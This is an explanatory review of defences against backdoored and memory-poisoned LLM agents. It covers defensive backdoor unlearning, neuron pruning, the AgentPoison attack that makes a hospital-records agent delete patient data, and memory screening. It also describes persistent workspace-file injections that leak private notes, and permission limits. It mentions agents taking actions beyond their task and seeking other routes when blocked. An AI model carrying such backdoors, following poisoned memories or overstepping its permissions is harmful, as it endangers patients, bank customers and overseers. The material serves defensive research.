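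Kim and Lee (2026), in *Merging Triggers, Breaking Backdoors*, got attack success rates at or near zero with a similar method. However, their defender adds the known triggers while training the model on the suspect data, and a bank that downloads a finished model does not have that data.

Huang and colleagues applied the method to agents that used Qwen3-8B for simulated banking, office and everyday tasks. The malicious actions included transferring money, changing a password and deleting files. The trigger could be the user's location, a range of network addresses, the language of the request or a formal writing style. Each attacker's backdoor worked in nearly every triggered task and almost never otherwise. The researchers then fine-tuned the agent to add the defender's backdoor, whose trigger and action always differed from the attacker's.

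In one experiment, the attacker's backdoor made the agent transfer money when a request came from a certain range of network addresses. The defender's backdoor made it send out a file when the request was in formal language. The agents had learned to write a fixed phrase in their reasoning when they recognised a trigger, so the researchers could measure recognition separately from action. The table defines the four possible outcomes of adding the defender's backdoor, using this example, and gives the number of experiments that ended in each.

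| Outcome | What the agent does when a request comes from the attacker's address range | Experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Erased | Transfers money in fewer than 5% of tasks and usually does not write the recognition phrase | 56 |
| Rerouted | Transfers money in at most 5% of tasks but still writes the phrase in at least half; may send out the file instead | 19 |
| Partial | Transfers money in some tasks, but fewer than half | 10 |
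| Persistent | Transfers money in at least half of tasks | 15 |

These add up to 100 because Huang and colleagues excluded 15 of their 115 experiments, in which the defender failed to implant their own backdoor. The figure of 56% erased is therefore a share of 100 experiments, not 115. Excluding the failures is reasonable, because a defender can test a known trigger and start again if it does not work.

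### After the defender's backdoor is gone

Adding the defender's backdoor almost completely stopped the attacker's action in 75 of the 100 experiments, counting both erased and rerouted backdoors. But a bank could not safely stop there, because in 8 of the 19 rerouted cases, the attacker's trigger made the agent carry out the defender's action at least half the time. Some agents in the "erased" group also did this, without writing the recognition phrase.

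The defender's backdoor is supposed to trigger a harmless action, but Huang and colleagues chose its action from the same list of malicious actions as the attacker's. A retrained banking agent that encounters the attacker's trigger might therefore change a customer's password instead of transferring money. Kim and Lee had their models produce strings of random words, which worked for text. A bank could have its agent write a line in a test log. If that line appeared without the defender's trigger, staff would know which request to search for the attacker's trigger.

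The next stage is to unlearn the defender's backdoor. Huang and colleagues compared two ways of doing this. In the first, the training examples show the agent completing the user's task without mentioning the trigger. In the second, they show the agent stating that it has recognised the trigger, refusing the malicious action and continuing with the task. Training the agent to ignore the trigger brought the attacker's success rate below 5% in 21 of 22 runs, and training it to refuse did so in 14 of 18. This is only weak evidence for preferring the first method, because a gap at least this large in its favour would occur by chance about one time in nine if the two were equally effective.

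After unlearning, the attacker's backdoor worked less than 5% of the time in 35 of 40 runs. This probably overstates how well unlearning works on the most persistent backdoors, because the runs were weighted towards backdoors that had not fully survived the previous stage. The defender's own action disappeared in 37 of the 40 runs and remained in 1% or 2% of triggered tasks in the other three.

The process had little effect on ordinary work overall. Before any fine-tuning, Qwen3-8B completed 50% to 69% of tasks, depending on the type of task, and the agents stayed in that range on average after unlearning. But two of the backdoors, when installed at the study's usual learning rate, left agents that completed at most 4% of their tasks. A bank would have to test the agent's ordinary performance after each stage and be ready to go back to an earlier copy.

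### How much of the effect comes from the second backdoor

Huang and colleagues did not compare their method with the same amount of clean fine-tuning. Clean training alone eliminated most of the attack's success in Zhan and colleagues' coding agents, so it might also explain the removal of some of the 56 backdoors.

Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026) made this comparison in *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, though with text models. They took models with several backdoors each and unlearned one at a time. On Llama-3.1-8B, unlearning a backdoor that switched the output to German also disabled one that switched it to French. Training on similar text without any triggers disabled neither. In another family of models, unlearning one language backdoor also removed a second, even though both had been introduced during pretraining.

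To explain when this happens, Bouger and colleagues measured how each removal changed the model's internal activity. For two removals $i$ and $j$, they calculated

$$D_{ij} = \sum_{\ell}\bigl|\bar d_i^{\,(\ell)} - \bar d_j^{\,(\ell)}\bigr|,$$

where $\bar d_i^{\,(\ell)}$ is the average size of the change that removal $i$ causes in part $\ell$ of the model. They measured these changes on text that contained the trigger of the backdoor they hoped to remove as a side effect. If $D_{ij}$ is small, unlearning the known backdoor has changed the model in much the same way as unlearning the other one directly would have. The smaller the distance, the less often the other backdoor still worked, with an average rank correlation of 0.93 on Llama-3.1-8B. A bank could not use this measure to check whether an unknown backdoor had gone, because calculating it requires the attacker's trigger.

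Backdoors that produced a fixed sentence were much harder to remove. Their success rates stayed near 100% unless the researchers targeted that type of backdoor. Agents that always issue the same malicious command might also be hard to defend against, although most of the backdoors in Huang and colleagues' experiments disappeared, and each of those had a fixed action too.

### Recognising a trigger without acting on it

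Training can stop an agent from acting on a trigger while leaving it able to recognise the trigger. Examples that teach the agent to refuse still include the recognition phrase, so they reinforce recognition while replacing the action. In three models that Huang and colleagues trained this way, the agent still recognised the defender's trigger every time but no longer took the malicious action.

Examples that teach the agent to ignore the trigger do not include the phrase. But they only correct what the agent writes and does, so the model may still detect the trigger internally. Huang and colleagues looked for signs of this in the agent from the money-transfer example after unlearning. They used J-lens, a method that estimates which words the activity in each layer makes the model more likely to write. When a request came from the attacker's address range, the words of a normal answer dominated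 the final layers, but words related to the trigger were still among the ten most strongly favoured.

The traces left after unlearning in that example may reflect a general tendency to check addresses rather than recognition of the attacker's range. Before any defence, J-lens also showed trigger-related words when the poisoned agent received a request from a harmless address, and they remained prominent until the last layer.

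If an agent still recognises its trigger after retraining, a small amount of later poisoning might reconnect the trigger to a harmful action, though this still needs testing. According to Huang and colleagues' summary of *Sleeper Agents*, training a model on inputs meant to provoke the bad behaviour may teach it to recognise its trigger better instead of removing the backdoor.

### Several backdoors in one agent

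An attacker might plant several backdoors so that some survive. Huang and colleagues trained agents with two, three or four backdoors at once, then added a defender's backdoor. This erased 28 of the 78 original backdoors (36%), compared with 56% when each agent started with one. Most of the additional survivors were rerouted or partly working rather than fully persistent.

Unlearning still worked on agents in which some of the attacker's backdoors had survived. The researchers unlearned only the defender's backdoors, and the success rate fell below 5% for 19 of the 21 original ones.

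Another experiment covered an easier situation, in which the defender already knows one of the attacker's triggers, as a bank might after investigating an incident. Unlearning that backdoor directly also removed 52 of the 60 other backdoors in the same agents (87%). Results varied between agents; for example, all 18 of the others disappeared in agents with three backdoors, but only four of six in agents with two.

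Unlearning the network-address trigger was the least effective choice. In one agent, a backdoor that transferred money when the user wrote in French still worked every time after this unlearning. A bank that finds and removes one backdoor should therefore keep checking the agent's transfers.

### Would it work on a real attacker's backdoor?

All of these agent experiments used one model with 8 billion parameters and one family of simulated tasks. The same team made both the attacker's and the defender's backdoors from the same lists of triggers and actions. The defender's training may have affected the attacker's backdoor partly because the two backdoors were so alike.

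When the attacker's and defender's triggers were of the same type, such as two languages, the attacker's backdoor never fully persisted. But triggers of the same type also shared a recognition phrase, and Huang and colleagues suggest that the new training linked this phrase to the defender's action. A real attacker has no reason to make an agent announce its trigger. In the main test by Pallakonda and colleagues, for example, the command-line agents never mentioned the malicious upload in their replies. Adding one defensive backdoor for each type of trigger it can think of may therefore not protect a bank.

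The triggers also appeared only in the user's request or in the instructions and user details given to the agent at the start. Retraining might affect backdoors differently if their triggers appear in web pages or tool results, as in the shopping and retail agents.

Whether a backdoor survived also depended on which teacher model wrote the poisoned traces. Huang and colleagues recreated five of the most persistent backdoors with traces from another teacher. The new versions worked just as reliably at first, but adding the defender's backdoor erased four of the five. A defender does not know how the attacker produced the traces, so cannot tell how likely a backdoor is to survive. An attacker could also test different traces against this defence before releasing the model.

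Without knowing the attacker's trigger, the bank also cannot confirm that the method has worked. Suppose one downloaded model in 100 has a backdoor, and the method removes 35 out of 40 backdoors, as in the unlearning runs. The risk that a retrained model still has a backdoor is then one in 800. That is a worthwhile reduction, but the bank would still need to limit and check what the agent does.

### Pruning the neurons behind a backdoor

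Pruning is an alternative to retraining, although the simple version that Li and Liang tried had little effect. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning*, published in July 2026, describes a more selective method called DeCNIP.

DeCNIP first searches for a phrase that makes the model treat harmful questions like ordinary ones. It then compares the average activity of each neuron, a small computing unit within a layer, on harmful questions with the phrase ($a_{\text{trig}}$) and on questions without it ($a_{\text{norm}}$). When both values are positive, it selects the neuron if

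$$a_{\text{trig}} - a_{\text{norm}} > \eta \quad\text{and}\quad \frac{a_{\text{trig}} - a_{\text{norm}}}{a_{\text{norm}}} > \lambda.$$

The thresholds $\eta$ and $\lambda$ require the increase to be large both in absolute terms and relative to the neuron's normal activity. In some parts of each layer, DeCNIP also selects neurons whose activity changes sign. It then greatly reduces the influence of the selected neurons, which make up about 0.1% of the total.

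Tests of DeCNIP covered five models with 7 to 9 billion parameters and four kinds of backdoor attack. On average, the attackers' original triggers worked 65.2% of the time before pruning and 2.5% afterwards. The phrases DeCNIP found worked 2.9% of the time after pruning. Fine-tuning on safety examples, the best of the seven other defences on average, left an attack success rate of 22.6%. The pruned models kept about 97% of their performance on ordinary tasks. On a 70-billion-parameter model, DeCNIP reduced the attack success rate from 56.5% to 7.3%.

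However, in the tests, DeCNIP used information that a real defender would not have. It kept a phrase only if that phrase's success rate exceeded 90% of the rate for the attacker's original trigger. A defender who does not know the trigger would have to set this threshold another way.

The tests also did not involve agents. Every backdoor made a model answer harmful questions, so the researchers knew what behaviour to search for. A bank would have to replace those questions with tasks in which a money transfer would be wrong, then search for phrases that make the agent transfer money anyway. Pruning the neurons involved in a malicious transfer could also stop the agent from making transfers that customers request, because both may depend on the same neurons.

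## A hospital-records agent with a poisoned memory

Retraining and pruning change a model's parameters, so they can only remove a backdoor in those parameters. In *AgentPoison*, Chen, Xiang and colleagues (2024) did not change the model's parameters. They added two entries to the memory of an agent that answers questions about hospital records. When a request contained the trigger, the agent issued a command to delete patient data in more than half of the tests.

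### How the agent uses past cases

Shi, Xu and colleagues (2024) built EHRAgent so that clinicians could search electronic health records without a data engineer's help. A clinician might ask how long a patient's last stay in intensive care was. The agent works out which tables it needs, writes a short program to find the answer, runs it, and corrects it if it fails.

EHRAgent keeps a memory of past questions and the programs that answered them. When a new question arrives, it looks up the most similar past cases and gives them to the model as examples. The memory starts with four examples, and the agent adds successful cases to it.

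The original agent measured similarity by counting the single-character edits needed to turn one question into another. Chen and colleagues used embeddings instead. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text, and texts with similar meanings usually have similar embeddings. If $E(q)$ is the embedding of the new question and $E(k)$ that of a stored one, their similarity is

$$\text{sim}(q,k) = \frac{E(q)^{\top}E(k)}{\lVert E(q)\rVert\,\lVert E(k)\rVert}.$$

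The agent retrieves the $K$ stored questions with the highest similarity, together with their solutions. If $\mathcal{E}_K(q,\mathcal{D})$ is what it retrieves from the memory $\mathcal{D}$, its next action is

$$a = \text{LLM}\bigl(q,\ \mathcal{E}_K(q,\mathcal{D})\bigr).$$

The agent's action depends on its memory as well as its model. The lookup ranks entries only by similarity, so a malicious example can rank as highly as a good one.

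### Two poisoned entries among 700

Each poisoned entry pairs a question containing the trigger with a solution that deletes a patient's data. Chen and colleagues chose a trigger that makes any question containing it resemble the poisoned entries more than the ordinary ones. When a question lacks the trigger, the agent retrieves ordinary entries and works normally.

Almost every attack tested worked well when the memory held only a few entries, so the researchers made the test harder by adding 700 successful cases to the memory. Two poisoned entries were then about 0.3% of the total. The paper's headline poisoning rate of less than 0.1% is correct for its driving and question-answering agents but not for the hospital-records agent.

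The table shows results for two models, each with two embedding systems. The third column covers only the tests in which every retrieved entry was poisoned.

| Model and embedding system | Every retrieved entry poisoned | Reasoning mentions deletion | Deletion command issued | Accuracy without trigger: poisoned / clean memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, DPR | 98.9% | 97.9% | 58.3% | 72.9% / 73.0% |
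| GPT-3.5, REALM | 97.9% | 91.7% | 53.7% | 74.8% / 71.6% |
| Llama 3 70B, DPR | 100% | 21.5% | 65.6% | 41.0% / 37.7% |
| Llama 3 70B, REALM | 96.7% | 7.7% | 68.9% | 34.4% / 32.8% |

The poisoning did not visibly harm normal work. Chen and colleagues drew their test questions from a sample of only 100, so chance could explain differences of a few points in either direction.

Once it had the poisoned examples, GPT-3.5 nearly always mentioned the deletion in its reasoning but often failed to issue the command. Llama 3 usually issued the command without first mentioning the deletion. A check like Li and Liang's ReAgent might catch both patterns, since a clinician who asks a question has not asked for a deletion, but Chen and colleagues did not test such a check.

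Rephrasing the whole request before the agent acts on it cut the attack success rate from 58.3% to 17.0% with GPT-3.5, while accuracy on normal questions stayed at about 75%. Rephrasing had failed against the trigger "sneakers" because a shopping request needs that word, but the trigger here had no medical meaning, so rephrasing could drop it. However, rephrasing barely helped the driving agent and did not help the question-answering agent, so it is not a dependable defence for agents with a memory.

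### What it would mean for a clinician

A clinician using the poisoned agent would have little reason to distrust it, because it answers ordinary questions normally and a deleted allergy or prescription can look like one that nobody ever recorded. Clinicians would be unlikely to type this trigger by accident, so the attacker would have to send the request or get the phrase into text that a clinician gives the agent, such as a referral letter.

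An ordinary question can also trigger a backdoor in an agent's memory. *Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction* (2025) describes an attacker who has only a regular user account. By asking misleading questions, the attacker gets the agent to store a false link between two patients. Another user who later asks about the first patient may receive the second patient's data. This could be more dangerous than deleting data, because the answer looks plausible and a clinician may prescribe based on it.

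Sunil, Sinha and colleagues (2026) tested this attack on a health-records agent in *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents*. With GPT-4o mini, the attack worked 62% of the time when the agent's memory was empty. It worked only 6.67% of the time when the memory already held six correct entries, two of them about the targeted patient. Sunil and colleagues expect a real hospital agent's much larger memory to protect it even more. But they attribute the effect to correct entries about the same patient, and a newly admitted patient would have none. They also tested only one pair of patients.

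This attack's success rate rose from 6% with three retrieved entries to 38% with ten, because the poisoned entries ranked too low to appear among the first three. In *AgentPoison*, the poisoned entries rank first, so retrieving more would probably dilute them with good examples. A hospital therefore cannot protect itself from both attacks by changing the number of retrieved entries.

The *AgentPoison* test is far from a working hospital system. EHRAgent answered questions about research datasets, not live records. Even with a clean memory, it was right at most 73% of the time, which is too low for clinical use. Chen and colleagues also assumed that the attacker could write to the memory and examine the embedding system, although their triggers often worked on other embedding systems.

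The attack counted as successful when the agent issued the deletion command. A hospital could block that command by giving the agent read-only access to its database, since answering questions does not require deleting anything. Read-only access would not prevent the agent from giving an answer about the wrong patient.

### Why scanning or retraining the model does not help

Microsoft's scanner examines a model's files, so it could correctly find no backdoor in EHRAgent's model while the agent remained dangerous because of its poisoned memory. Retraining has a similar problem, because the agent is supposed to follow examples from its memory, and training it to ignore them would also stop it learning from good ones.

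Replacing the model leaves the poisoned entries in the agent's memory, and a newer model may follow them too. *BackdoorAgent* includes coding tasks in which the attacker wants the agent to do something destructive, such as delete a database. The *AgentPoison* attack succeeded in 87% of these tasks with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 75% with GPT-5.2.

The same benchmark compares attacks on an agent's planning, memory and tools. On GPT models, the average attack success rate, which measures how often the agent did what the attacker wanted, was 43.58% for attacks on planning, 77.97% for memory and 60.28% for tools. The abstract calls these same figures rates of trigger persistence, but the paper does not define persistence as a separate measure, and the figures do not show how long a trigger stayed in the trace.

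| Model family | Planning | Memory | Tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT | 43.58% | 77.97% | 60.28% |
| Claude | 10.43% | 54.82% | 23.07% |
| Gemini | 39.49% | 75.39% | 48.98% |
| Qwen | 35.41% | 55.45% | 54.45% |
| DeepSeek | 27.84% | 38.91% | 42.20% |

Memory attacks did best in every model family except DeepSeek, though the comparison depends heavily on which attacks the researchers chose. The GPT figures are averages over GPT-4o mini and GPT-5 mini on coding, question-answering and driving tasks. The planning figure comes from a single attack, BadChain. The tool figure combines two attacks that averaged 88% and 33%, so the better tool attack beat the memory average.

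The GPT averages also leave out the web tasks, on which most attacks failed against GPT-4o mini. Including them would lower the memory figure to about 68%, the tool figure to 52% and the planning figure to 37%, but would not change their order.

With GPT models, memory attacks also succeeded more often as the poisoning ratio rose, from 53% of the time at a ratio of 0.1 to 78% at 0.2 and 98% at 0.5. The headline figure therefore matches a ratio of 0.2. If that ratio means a fifth of the memory was poisoned, it is about 70 times the share that Chen and colleagues poisoned in the health-records agent.

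### Why token probabilities gave little warning

*BackdoorAgent* also tests a type of detector designed for models that give a single response. The detector compares the probability that the suspect model gives each token with the probability from a reference model. A simple version of the comparison is the ratio

$$R = \frac{p_{\text{suspect}}(\text{token} \mid \text{context})}{p_{\text{reference}}(\text{token} \mid \text{context})}.$$

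If the backdoor is in the suspect model's parameters, that model may assign the attacker's text a probability of 0.9 while a clean reference model assigns it 0.001. This ratio of 900 is easy to notice.

In the driving, question-answering and coding agents, the tokens the attacker wanted were only slightly, and inconsistently, more probable than other tokens. The detector was only modestly better than guessing at telling backdoored outputs from clean ones. *BackdoorAgent* attributes this to the way agents work, since the harm may come several steps after the trigger, when the context also contains normal reasoning, retrieved documents and tool results.

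This detector probably has another weakness against memory attacks. If both models read the same poisoned example, both may assign the deletion a high probability. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.8, for example, give a ratio of only 1.1, because the suspect model is doing what a clean model would do with the same context.

### Controlling what enters the memory

Filters for injected instructions often miss a poisoned entry because it can look like a valid fact or a successful past case. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) therefore recommends checks when the agent writes to its memory, starting with narrow rules about what it may store. *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* (2026) proposes keeping new entries apart from trusted memory until the software around the agent approves them. Trusted entries must also have a fixed structure, which makes the memory safer but less flexible.

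A data engineer could check each new program before the health-records agent uses it as an example. This would take time, but a few hundred entries are manageable. Limiting who can write to the memory would stop an outsider, but not a member of staff who misleads the agent into writing a poisoned entry. Giving each user a separate memory would help against that attacker, although *Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction* warns that someone could pose as another user. Separate memories would also prevent clinicians from benefiting from their colleagues' past questions.

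Language models can screen entries automatically, but some attacks still succeed. *HEAMS* (2026) tested 360 memory attacks on a system called MilaMem. Without screening, 60% of answers followed the poisoned memory. When a model screened entries both before storing them and after retrieving them, this fell to 11.39% (41 answers).

Sunil and colleagues gave each new entry a trust score based on checks such as whether its program was safe and relevant. With GPT-4o mini, the system rejected all 23 entries it considered, including harmless ones, so the agent could not learn anything. With Gemini 2.0 Flash, it stored 82 entries, 54 of them malicious. It gave every one the maximum score, so later checks based on that score would not have removed any. The system could also check answers against the dataset's correct answers, which a hospital would not have for a new question.

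False alarms can make screening impractical even when it catches most poisoned entries. On one health-records agent, a general detection prompt caught 123 of 135 malicious entries but also flagged 34 of 50 harmless ones. At those rates, a hospital screening the memory in *AgentPoison* would probably catch both poisoned entries, but it would also discard about 476 of the 700 harmless ones.

Screening may also fail against attackers who adapt to it. *Hidden in Memory* (2026) reports that strengthened instructions limited the poisoning success rate to 6.2% on the model Kimi-K2.6, but an attack adapted to those instructions raised it to 64.6%.

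### Checking origins and comparing entries

Defenders can record each entry's origin, which an attacker may find harder to fake than the text. In *MemShield*, Deshmukh and Das use information about when and how entries arrived, because coordinated attacks often leave patterns in it. Two entries from a trusted colleague's account might show no such pattern, but investigators could still use the record to identify which account to examine.

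Another defence, *A-MemGuard* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025), compares memory entries with each other, because a poisoned entry may look harmless on its own and cause harm only in a particular context. According to *MemForm* (2026), it works out what reasoning each retrieved entry would lead to, then flags entries whose reasoning differs too much from the rest. It saves the flagged reasoning as a lesson about what to avoid. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* reports that *A-MemGuard* stopped more than 95% of attacks but left the system able to handle about 15% less work.

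Like the voting in RobustRAG, this comparison fails when every retrieved entry is poisoned, as happened in at least 96.7% of triggered tests in *AgentPoison*. When the agent retrieves only one entry, there is nothing to compare it with, and the version in *MemForm* skips the check. *Your Agent's Memories Are Not Its Own* (2026) describes an attack that forges the agent's past reasoning and succeeds up to 100% of the time against existing defences, including *A-MemGuard*. A hospital could instead compare retrieved entries with a small set of examples that staff have checked. An attacker could not outvote those examples by adding entries to the ordinary memory.

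### What the defences cost when there is no attack

Since most requests are harmless, a hospital also needs to know how a defence affects normal work. In *The Price of Safety*, Bhowmik (2026) tested four memory defences on ordinary conversations, with 255 questions in each of three runs. The most active defence used a language model to check each retrieved memory and drop any it classified as untrustworthy. It removed 2.2% of the memories it checked, including at least one for 14.9% of questions. A reviewer examined a sample of 50 removals and found that the memory's content justified only two.

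These removals had no detectable effect on accuracy. The estimated change was a gain of 0.6 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from a loss of 2.6 to a gain of 3.8. Using all four defences together increased the tokens processed by 4.5%. The drawbacks therefore seem small, but a hospital would have to repeat the test on its own questions, because a missing memory may matter much more when the agent needs an example of how to find a patient's drug allergies than it does in conversation.

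The test is also weak evidence about checks on message origin, because the dataset did not record where each message came from. The system treated every message as the user's, so these checks never blocked anything.

### Deleting entries and rolling back

A poisoned memory entry, once found, is much easier to remove than a backdoor in a model's parameters. Staff can read the entry, delete it and rerun the triggered request to check that the behaviour has stopped.

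If they do not know which entries are poisoned, they could use a method like DREAM, from *Forgetting is Not Always Bad* by Liu, Liang and colleagues (2026). DREAM uses small disturbances to find memories that respond abnormally, then suppresses those and strengthens the others. Liu and colleagues report that it reduced the success of backdoor attacks by more than 95% while largely preserving normal performance.

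Deleting the original poisoned entry may not be enough, because the agent can store the result of a triggered task as a new example. *A-MemGuard* describes this as a cycle in which one error makes similar errors more likely. To break the cycle, staff need to know which later entries came from tasks that used the poisoned one, so the agent would have to record which examples it retrieved for each task.

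Without such records, a hospital could restore the agent's whole memory from a copy made before the attack. Vectorize's *Agent Memory Guard vs Hindsight Memory Defense* lists saved copies and rollback as features of Agent Memory Guard, a tool from the security organisation OWASP, but gives no test results for them. Rolling back removes the poisoned entry and everything the agent derived from it, along with any good examples stored since the copy was made. The hospital must also know roughly when the poisoning happened, which is difficult if the trigger stayed unused for months. Restoring the memory does not restore deleted patient records, so the hospital needs a separate backup of its database.

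## Limiting what a backdoored agent can do

An attacker can also store a backdoor in the workspace files that an agent rereads in later sessions. *From Prompt Injection to Persistent Control* tests a defence called DASGuard, which is meant to keep an attacker's instructions out of those files. DASGuard does not address backdoors in a model's parameters, so a company also needs limits that hold whatever the model outputs.

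### A rule saved in one task and followed in another

Suppose an agent saves a project note from an outside source, and the note requires a short diagnostic section in every release report. Later the agent saves a settings file that defines this section as text copied from the user's private notes. When the user asks for a release report, the agent follows both files and copies the private notes into a shared document. Someone who checked each step separately would see a reporting rule, a setting and a routine report, and could miss the leak.

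The researchers built 339 attacks of this kind in simulated workspaces, with 919 steps where the agent encounters the attacker's text. The attacker could supply content for the agent to read but could not change the user's request or the model. GPT-5.4 carried out none of the attackers' goals in the AgentDojo test, but without a defence it did what the attacker wanted in 95.5% of these steps. Defences that mainly examine the current prompt or action left the rate at 88.7% or higher. An adapted version of CaMeL, which restricts how data can flow between tools, lowered it to 74.3%.

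### Tracking where the text came from

DASGuard sits between the agent and its tools and labels each piece of content by origin. It trusts the user's text and the system's own instructions. It treats a workspace file as clean unless the file overlaps with something it flagged earlier, and treats everything else, such as tool output, as untrusted.

When the agent edits a file, DASGuard first applies the edit to a temporary copy and searches the changed passages for text that could act as an instruction. It also joins nearby fragments that form an instruction only when combined. For each flagged passage $f$, it then decides as follows:

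$$\text{decision}(f)=\begin{cases}\text{block} & \text{if } f \text{ reaches a protected target without authorisation},\\ \text{keep} & \text{if trusted text authorises } f,\\ \text{sanitise} & \text{if } \text{Risk}(f)\ge\theta \text{ and the source is not trusted},\\ \text{keep} & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

Protected targets include outgoing messages and the agent's own instruction files. The risk score combines the passage's source, destination and wording with any earlier findings, and $\theta$ is the threshold for acting on it. Sanitising means deleting the instruction or marking it as an unverified claim. DASGuard keeps a record of what it flagged, so it can detect the same text when the agent copies it elsewhere. But if it misses a planted passage at first, it later treats the file containing that passage as clean.

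With DASGuard, the attack success rate fell from 95.5% to 15.8%. Most of the benefit came from the labels of origin, since the rate was 92.7% without them. Removing the memory of earlier steps raised the rate only to 20.1%. Falsified documents were the hardest attacks to stop, with a success rate of 29.0%.

DASGuard also disrupted 12 of 92 harmless steps (13.0%), compared with one when the agent had no defence. With so few steps, the true rate could plausibly be between 8% and 21%. The harmless tasks had four steps on average, so if disruptions were independent, about 43% of such tasks would have at least one. Ordinary work might be disrupted less often, because some of the harmless tasks were designed to resemble attacks.

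The average time was 31.0 seconds with DASGuard and 43.0 without it. However, the researchers measured these times during attacks, when a blocked agent may finish sooner, so the figures do not show whether DASGuard slows normal work. The researchers also did not test attackers who knew how DASGuard works.

### Limits outside the model

A backdoor in the model's parameters does not need a saved instruction, so tracing text may reveal nothing. A company also cannot rely on the model to limit its own actions. *Evaluating Privilege Usage of Agents with Real-World Tools* (2026) reports that attacks succeeded 90.55% of the time on agents that decide one step at a time and 79.05% on agents that plan first. Yet according to *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025), an agent can typically call all of its tools, even those the task does not need.

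The usual remedy in computer security is least privilege, which means giving a program only the access its task requires. *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* (2026) notes that such limits, when enforced outside the model, "keep their guarantees whatever the model does". The Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief on Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026) recommends least privilege, isolated environments and monitoring to companies that deploy agents.

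*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that checks every tool call against rules about the tool's name and inputs. If a user asks an agent to summarize recent emails and send the summary to the user's own Slack account, the rules allow the agent to read those emails and message that account. A call that forwards the inbox to a stranger matches no rule, so Progent blocks it. Ordinary code makes this check, and the same call under the same rules always gets the same answer.

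A language model writes the rules from the user's request and proposes changes as the agent learns more. If $A(P)$ is the set of calls that the current rules allow and $A(P')$ the set under the proposed rules, Progent applies the change automatically only when

$$A(P') \subseteq A(P).$$

Progent requires approval for any permission change that would allow a new call. In the AgentDojo tests, which include banking tasks, only 6% of changes needed approval. Progent cut the attack success rate in these tests from 39.9% to 1.0% with little effect on ordinary tasks, even though the researchers had it approve every new permission automatically.

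These attacks were prompt injections, and Shi and colleagues assume that the attacker cannot alter the model. The check should still work against a backdoor, because it examines only the call, not the agent's reason for making it. But a bank should not use the same downloaded model to run the agent and write the rules, because a backdoored model could then write its own permissions.

Other systems separate untrusted material from commands. According to *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), IsolateGPT runs untrusted applications in separate compartments, while FIDES labels data by trustworthiness and confidentiality and checks the labels before each tool call. The trustworthiness labels mainly help against planted text, but the confidentiality labels could also restrain a backdoored model, because a rule can forbid sending patient records outside the hospital regardless of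 why the agent tries to send them.

### What the limits cost

*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) argues that researchers should judge least privilege not only by the attacks it prevents but also by the actions it wrongly refuses, the delay it adds and the burden it puts on users. In *Permission Denied*, Davidovich, Amar and colleagues (2026) partly measured these drawbacks for 12 coding agents on 89 command-line tasks. Their strictest setting made most files read-only, removed administrator rights and limited network access to about 205 approved domains.

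The success rate fell by 7.1 to 18.3 percentage points, depending on the agent, and the cost per task rose by 16.0% to 167.3%. When blocked, agents usually kept looking for another way, then ran out of time or produced a wrong solution.

Seven tasks were impossible under these limits. On the other 82, average success fell from 72.5% to 65.1%, and removing administrator rights alone accounted for 5.6 of the 7.4 percentage points lost. The loss was concentrated in 32 tasks whose standard solution relied on something the limits blocked. A company can therefore run its known solutions under the planned limits to see which tasks its agent will do worse on. A retail agent with a few fixed tools would probably lose less than a coding agent that often has to install software.

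### Deleting files

An agent that can write only inside its project folder cannot delete anything outside it. *PegasusAI Studio* (2026) describes a system for scientific work in which agents edit freely inside the user's workflow and data folders. They must ask before writing anywhere else, including to their own settings, where a change could widen their permissions. The user can turn this confirmation off.

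Inside the folder, a company can allow some changes and forbid others. In Li and Liang's salary example, a database account that could change rows but not delete them would have stopped the deletion, but the agent could still have set every salary to zero. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) points out that agents look for another route when denied permission. A backup that the agent cannot reach would limit the harm from either action to the time needed to restore the data.

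Another option is to have a person confirm irreversible actions. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes a common arrangement in which software blocks forbidden actions, allows low-risk ones and sends the rest to a person. This avoids constant prompts, which people learn to approve without reading.

People still approve many actions they should refuse. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the assigned task. Participants who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of the actions that went beyond the task. Twelve of 34 let the agent permanently delete an old work timesheet, which the task did not call for. A backdoored agent's request could look just like this one, although the deletion in the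 study was not an attack.

Letting people write their own rules in advance did not help. Participants in that group mostly chose to have the agent ask them each time, then approved 17 of 29 requests to delete the timesheet.

Prompts can also be hard to understand. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105. In 80 reports, users had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the files.

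### Sending records to an unknown server

A list of approved destinations would have stopped the data leaks in the retail study. The network has to enforce the list, since a backdoored model may ignore a written instruction. *Caging the Agents* (Maiti, 2026) describes such a design for nine agents at a healthcare technology company. Each agent can reach only the services its work requires. A separate program holds the access keys and adds them to the agent's requests, so the agent has no keys to leak.

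The company had not finished moving to this design when Maiti described it, and its newest servers only filtered the domain names that agents looked up. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) reports that only some agents have even basic network filtering. It recommends applying the same restrictions to email and messaging, because data can leave through those channels too.

A list of approved destinations does not help when the attacker can read what arrives at one of them, or when the agent sends an approved recipient data they should not receive. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who wants an auditor to receive only summary totals. The agent copies raw invoice rows into a report, then asks to send the report to the auditor. The tool and the recipient are both permitted, and the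 file name looks normal.

Hossain and colleagues tested whether 80 volunteers would catch requests like this. With an ordinary approval prompt, the volunteers approved 55.0% of unsafe requests. That fell to 32.5% when the screen also showed the user's original instruction and a full log of the agent's actions. It was 24.2% when the screen described the combined effect of those actions, though chance could explain the difference between 32.5% and 24.2%. Approval of harmless requests fell from 91.7% with the ordinary prompt to 85.8% with the screen describing the combined effect.

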